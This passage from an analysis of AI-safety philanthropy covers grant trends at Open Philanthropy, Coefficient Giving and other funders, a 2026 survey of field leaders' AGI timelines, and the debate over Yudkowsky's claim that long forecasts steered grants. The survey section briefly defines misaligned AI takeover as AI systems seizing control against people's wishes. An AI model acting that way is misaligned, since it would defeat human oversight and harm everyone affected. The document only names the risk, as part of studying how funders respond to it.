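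Asset prices affect how much both large donors give. Open Philanthropy cut its spending plans in 2022 when Moskovitz's Meta shares fell, and Tallinn tied his pledge to the price of ether. New money also affects how much is given. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the amount Longview directs to AI safety will rise from $60 million in 2025 to about $350 million in 2026, and that Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, will go from $30 million to $100 million. It expects Manifund, where small donors and independent grantmakers choose the projects, to stay at $6 million. Manifund's users follow the same AI news as other funders, so the difference probably has more to do with which donors have become richer than with that news.

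Staff numbers limit how fast a foundation can react, as Open Philanthropy found in 2024. About 70 staff now work on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, according to the bulletin. If the organisation wanted to spend more in 2022 but couldn't until 2025, its grants would rise three years after its beliefs changed. Cotra predicted something like this in 2022, when she shortened her timelines but expected no change in funding.

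A funder's total giving can rise because more people apply, even if its standards stay the same. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made 89 grants in 2025 and lists about 115 for the 2026 main round. The average grant also grew, from about $390,000 to $550,000, so the rise in the number of grants explains less than half of the increase in total funding.

Multi-year awards are the most serious problem for Coefficient Giving's figures, because it reports commitments rather than payments. Suppose a foundation that gives the same organisations $350 million a year switches from one-year to three-year grants in 2026. It would commit $1.05 billion that year, and its totals would match Coefficient Giving's almost exactly, even though its grantees could spend no more in 2026 than in 2025. Longer grants can't explain the whole increase, since Resolution and Tsimerman's institute are new, but nobody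 outside Coefficient Giving can say how much of it they account for.

Public grant lists are incomplete, and the grants they do include can be misleading. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* couldn't estimate the size of Coefficient Giving's unpublished AI grants. Policy and security projects may have good reasons to keep their funding private, and much of their work is quick, so public lists might understate funding for quick work. A grant can also mark the end of a funder's support. Open Philanthropy's database includes an "exit grant" to the Center for AI Safety, worth about a year of running costs, which counts toward the yearly total just as a grant to a new recipient would.

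### Verdicts

"Cannot be told" in this table means that the records fit both a shift towards short timelines and no shift at all.

| Funder | Higher spending rate | More work with a short payoff delay | Faster decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving | Probably, from 2025. Global health spending rose too, so timelines are at most part of the cause. | Cannot be told. Doctoral fellowships stopped, but the largest known grants of 2026 build new organisations. | Yes, by its own account. AI tools and a simpler approval process may explain it. |
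| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Cannot be told. The 2026 main round nearly doubled, but Tallinn's part of it stayed level and his wealth isn't public. | Yes for the largest grants between 2021 and 2025, partly because new organisations had appeared. Cannot be told for 2026. | Mixed. It holds fewer main rounds, but pays about a fifth of the money early. |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Cannot be told. It spent roughly what donors gave it until it closed. | Cannot be told without recent payout reports. | No. Applicants faced delays in 2023, and fixed rounds returned in 2025. |

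## Surveys and disputes about whether timelines steered the money

Grant records can't show what grantmakers were thinking, but people in the field have commented on it in a 2026 survey and in a long argument over whether Open Philanthropy had relied on the wrong forecasts.

### What field leaders said in February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI and which problems deserved more resources. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

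The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked when this would be feasible, regardless of how slowly employers adopted it. The median answer for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The median for a 25% chance was 2030, based on 48 answers. The definition includes manual jobs, and one respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

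Attendees then rated whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to each type of risk, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's wishes, averaged −0.14. Attendees who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for this risk, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer.

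Among these 59 people, beliefs about timelines were correlated with beliefs about allocation, but timelines may not have caused the difference. Attendees with shorter timelines also tended to think that human extinction or permanent disempowerment was more likely, which is a reason to want more money for preventing an AI takeover, whenever AGI comes. The link between timelines and risk estimates was weak, with a correlation of −0.25, so timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. It could explain some of the split between the two groups, but probably not all of it.

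A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The memos mattered most for the survey's clearest result, an average score of +0.78 for work to stop people using AI to seize power, because several popular memos had argued for such work.

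One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

Selection also affects the dates, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, so a meeting of the field's leaders will include few of them. Another commenter compared the results with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Half of their median dates for full automation fell between about 2045 and some time after 2120. That survey used a different definition and is more than two years older, but neither difference easily explains such a wide gap.

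The critic also pointed out that the question about resources, which concerned what the field should do "on the current margin", was ambiguous. Attendees who imagined the field growing could vote for more of everything, while those who imagined a fixed budget had to vote for less of something. Misaligned AI takeover was the obvious candidate for less because it already received so much. A score of −0.14 could therefore come from people who considered it the most important risk.

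The survey provides even less information about funders. The published results don't identify which respondents controlled money, and attendees said what the whole field should do, which may differ from what they would do with their own budgets. The organisers also didn't ask about the choice between quick and slow work, so an attendee who wanted more money for preventing AI takeover could have meant emergency policy projects or doctorates. Their closest question was which sub-fields needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were near the top, and technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, chosen by 15%. The published results don't break these answers down by timeline.

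### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought money from Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky set out a criticism he had been making in private and invited people with inside knowledge to correct it.

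He claimed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, especially those in Oxford, had bad timelines and bad estimates of the risk from AI, that these beliefs controlled funding, and that the organisation had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main examples were Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median 30 years away, and a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

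Yudkowsky would count only opinions from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He said ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable, and he suspected Open Philanthropy of adopting whatever opinions would earn approval from the people it cared about. Its later views would therefore not show how it had reasoned before. He also ruled out forum posts by mid-level employees and evidence that staff had merely been free to disagree. He wanted examples of people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates having real power over grants or publicity.

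### Whether the forecasts were bad

Open Philanthropy's published forecasts from 2020 and 2021 mostly fit Yudkowsky's description. Cotra's median was about 2050, Karnofsky's was about 2060, and Davidson gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2100. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Open Philanthropy funded, knew some staff views that weren't public. In the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, this researcher agreed that if one had to assign beliefs to the organisation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% risk of "utter AI ruin", though this left out much detail.

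Staff opinions on risk varied more than Carlsmith's 5% suggests. In a 2021 survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, four Open Philanthropy employees put the chance of AI systems drastically reducing the value of the future by not doing what their operators intended at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Participants in Yudkowsky's thread also found that Karnofsky had written in August 2022, before ChatGPT, that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

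The claim about Oxford is wrong on timelines, at least for the people who have produced records. Toby Ord replied that in 2017 he had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. The medians of their eight distributions were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of those dates is 2034, a year later than the median at the 2026 summit. Will MacAskill added that his own timelines had been wrong then, but that nobody should treat his views as representative of Oxford. He also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

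Whether a 2050 median was bad depends partly on what event it forecast. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed out that Cotra's standard, a tenfold rise in economic growth, means growth of 20% to 30% a year. He still thought 2050 was reasonable for that and gave 2045 as his own median. It is too early to score Cotra's forecast, but she and her former boss, Karnofsky, have both moved to earlier dates. Karnofsky wrote in the thread that he now puts the chance of AGI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepted that this could count as "bad AI timelines", depending on how foreseeable the change was.

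Yudkowsky's own record is hard to compare because he avoided giving dates. One participant inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from two pieces of evidence. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet, though not very seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in 2022 he remarked on whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten. Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish a long calculation from false premises. But a grantmaker who doesn't know still has to choose grants, and those choices will favour some arrival dates over others.

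### Whether they controlled the grants

The second claim matters most for how funders allocate money, and Yudkowsky's main evidence for it is a private conversation. He remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view and would determine MIRI's chances of a grant. The former CHAI researcher, by contrast, remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to share an opinion for fear that grantees would adjust their beliefs to match. Both memories could be accurate, since the organisation had many employees.

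A participant who posts as Buck argued that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. Buck said many staff thought they had more influence over the future if AI came early, so they focused on that case even if it wasn't the most likely. The former CHAI researcher agreed that a longer median timeline would have made little difference to grants for technical research.

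Suppose a grantmaker must choose between a project that helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and another that helps only if it arrives later. In 2020 Cotra put the chance of arrival by 2036 at about 15%. At those odds, the first project is the better choice if it would do more than 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, times as much good in its scenario as the second would in its own. That is possible if hardly anyone else is preparing for early arrival. With Cotra's 2022 figure of 35%, the first project would need to do only about 1.9 times as much good. A funder with a 30-year median can therefore reasonably spend most of its money preparing for arrival within 15 years, but its forecast still affects which projects are good enough to fund.

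In support, Buck cited Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as a reason for ranking AI so highly. Yudkowsky had already said that admitting to a 10% chance by 2036 was no excuse. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, while someone else shouts for people to get to the lifeboats. The comparison is a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't support his claim about control. Karnofsky was in charge of the work, and six years before ChatGPT he gave the possibility that AI would arrive early as a reason for funding it. Cotra's 2021 account, that the organisation was betting on a plausible case for AI within 10 to 20 years, is also early enough to meet Yudkowsky's test.

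Karnofsky replied that when he oversaw the AI work between 2016 and 2022, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already making the best grants for each case. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He compared himself to a trader who can make good decisions about whether to buy a share and how to hedge the risk without working out a full probability distribution for its future price.

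This is the most direct first-hand account of a funder planning for particular AI arrival dates, but Karnofsky gave it years later, while defending his record. He didn't say which grants resulted from the exercise or how much money they received. The conclusions for a three-year timeline should have been quite different from those for a ten-year one, and a list of them would be better evidence than his recollection of having considered the question.

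He also doubted that acting more like people with shorter timelines would have improved the grants. He recalled that many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and that some treated the amount of money paid out as a target in itself. A comment on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, makes a similar point about MIRI, that a funder can be right about timelines and still back a poor plan. On this account, more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have supported a plan for a small team to build a self-improving, friendly AI.

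Yudkowsky did not accept Buck's evidence as an answer. He replied that when funders tell researchers that AI is probably many years away and won't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. Buck called this a poor description of what the staff had believed. By then Yudkowsky was objecting to the quality of the work that Open Philanthropy's attitude encouraged, which is different from claiming that a 30-year median decided its grants. The documents contradict the claim about the median, but they don't show whether grantees wrote what they thought the funder wanted to hear.

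They also don't show why MIRI received the amount it did. One participant recalled Open Philanthropy explaining that it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. If so, MIRI's reputation affected the amount, whatever Open Philanthropy's timelines were.

In a separate Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Cirstea complained that Open Philanthropy and the wider community had not visibly changed their spending plans even after their timelines shortened. This criticism fits the 2022 record better than Yudkowsky's does, since Cotra expected her new forecast not to change funding. It fits 2026 much less well, because Coefficient Giving's commitments had risen sharply by then.

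### Whether Open Philanthropy promoted them

Open Philanthropy's leaders did bring long timelines to a wider audience. Karnofsky presented Cotra's forecast to lay readers in 2021, and in *Where AI forecasting stands today* he disclosed that he was co-chief executive of the organisation that had produced many of the reports he was summarising. He defended her method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of it. Yudkowsky has a point that readers give a forecast extra weight when a large funder backs it.

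His claim that this came "at the expense of saner beliefs" is much weaker. Most people in 2021 weren't expecting transformative AI at all, so a forecast of 2050 or 2060 would have moved them towards earlier dates. Karnofsky also told readers he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 as high as 40% or 50%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the 2015 paper on scenarios where AI comes soon, saw the reports as honest attempts to publish the reasoning so that others could challenge it.

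At least one prominent forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, used Cotra's work to reach a much earlier date. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, said he had changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people are choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo thought the model had changed his intuitions, but in either case he could use the report to argue for short timelines.

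One participant's account suggests that people near Open Philanthropy kept discussion of short timelines private. The participant described a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior AI advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important without seeing that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of unnamed speakers. If it is right, the public forecasts gave an incomplete picture of what Open Philanthropy was hearing, for a reason unrelated to pleasing donors or friends.

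Davidson's later report on how quickly AI could take off, which suggested considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's, came out two months after ChatGPT. A sceptic might suspect that Open Philanthropy held it back until its conclusion was acceptable. Someone who worked on the model replied that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, that Davidson spent the next year on feedback and checks, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. This shows that staff took shorter timelines seriously before ChatGPT, though not that they publicised them then.

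Before ChatGPT, the clearest public dissent from a 30-year median was Cotra's August 2022 revision of her own forecast. Yudkowsky's rules might exclude it because it was an employee's forum post. That would be odd, since one of his main complaints was about the influence of her earlier forecast, which she had released as a draft for comment.

Yudkowsky also cited the 2023 worldviews contest, saying all the prize money had gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. But the judges had asked for challenges to their own beliefs, and the winning entries barely changed the judges' minds. Yudkowsky also suspected forecasters of telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Another participant replied that professional forecasters had been far more sceptical of fast AI progress than Open Philanthropy's staff. In 2022 the forecasters had predicted that the most expensive training run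 of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had projected $1 billion for 2025. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given higher figures.

lukeprog, who works on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, published a personal view that was closer to Yudkowsky's than to Carlsmith's. lukeprog, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to expect that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. After giving weight to other people's opinions, he was less sure. He thought people who believed the stronger version should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly".

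### Karnofsky's move into direct work

Grantmakers can also respond to AI by changing their own work, as Cotra did when she stopped running the technical safety programme in 2024. Karnofsky had stepped back from general management a year earlier. Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* that from 8 March he would spend about three months, possibly longer, exploring direct work. He planned to begin with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release systems that independent tests showed were too dangerous. Companies would follow the standards voluntarily at first, and governments might enforce them later.

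Karnofsky also said he had always hoped to help build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely, a motive unrelated to AI timelines. He disclosed that his wife owned shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and said this conflict of interest might limit him to an advisory role.

In July 2023 Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and became its director of AI strategy. In Open Philanthropy's announcement, he explained that he wanted to work only on AI, for the reasons he had given when he took leave, and that he did not yet want to start or join another organisation. He left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institute. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, reported that Karnofsky would study which AI capabilities could raise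 the risk of a global catastrophe and how to detect them early.

Safety standards could affect AI companies within a year or two, much sooner than most capacity building could. But Karnofsky was choosing how to use his own time, and Open Philanthropy could keep funding slow work after he left. It did lose an experienced leader while it was struggling to hire senior people for its technical AI work.
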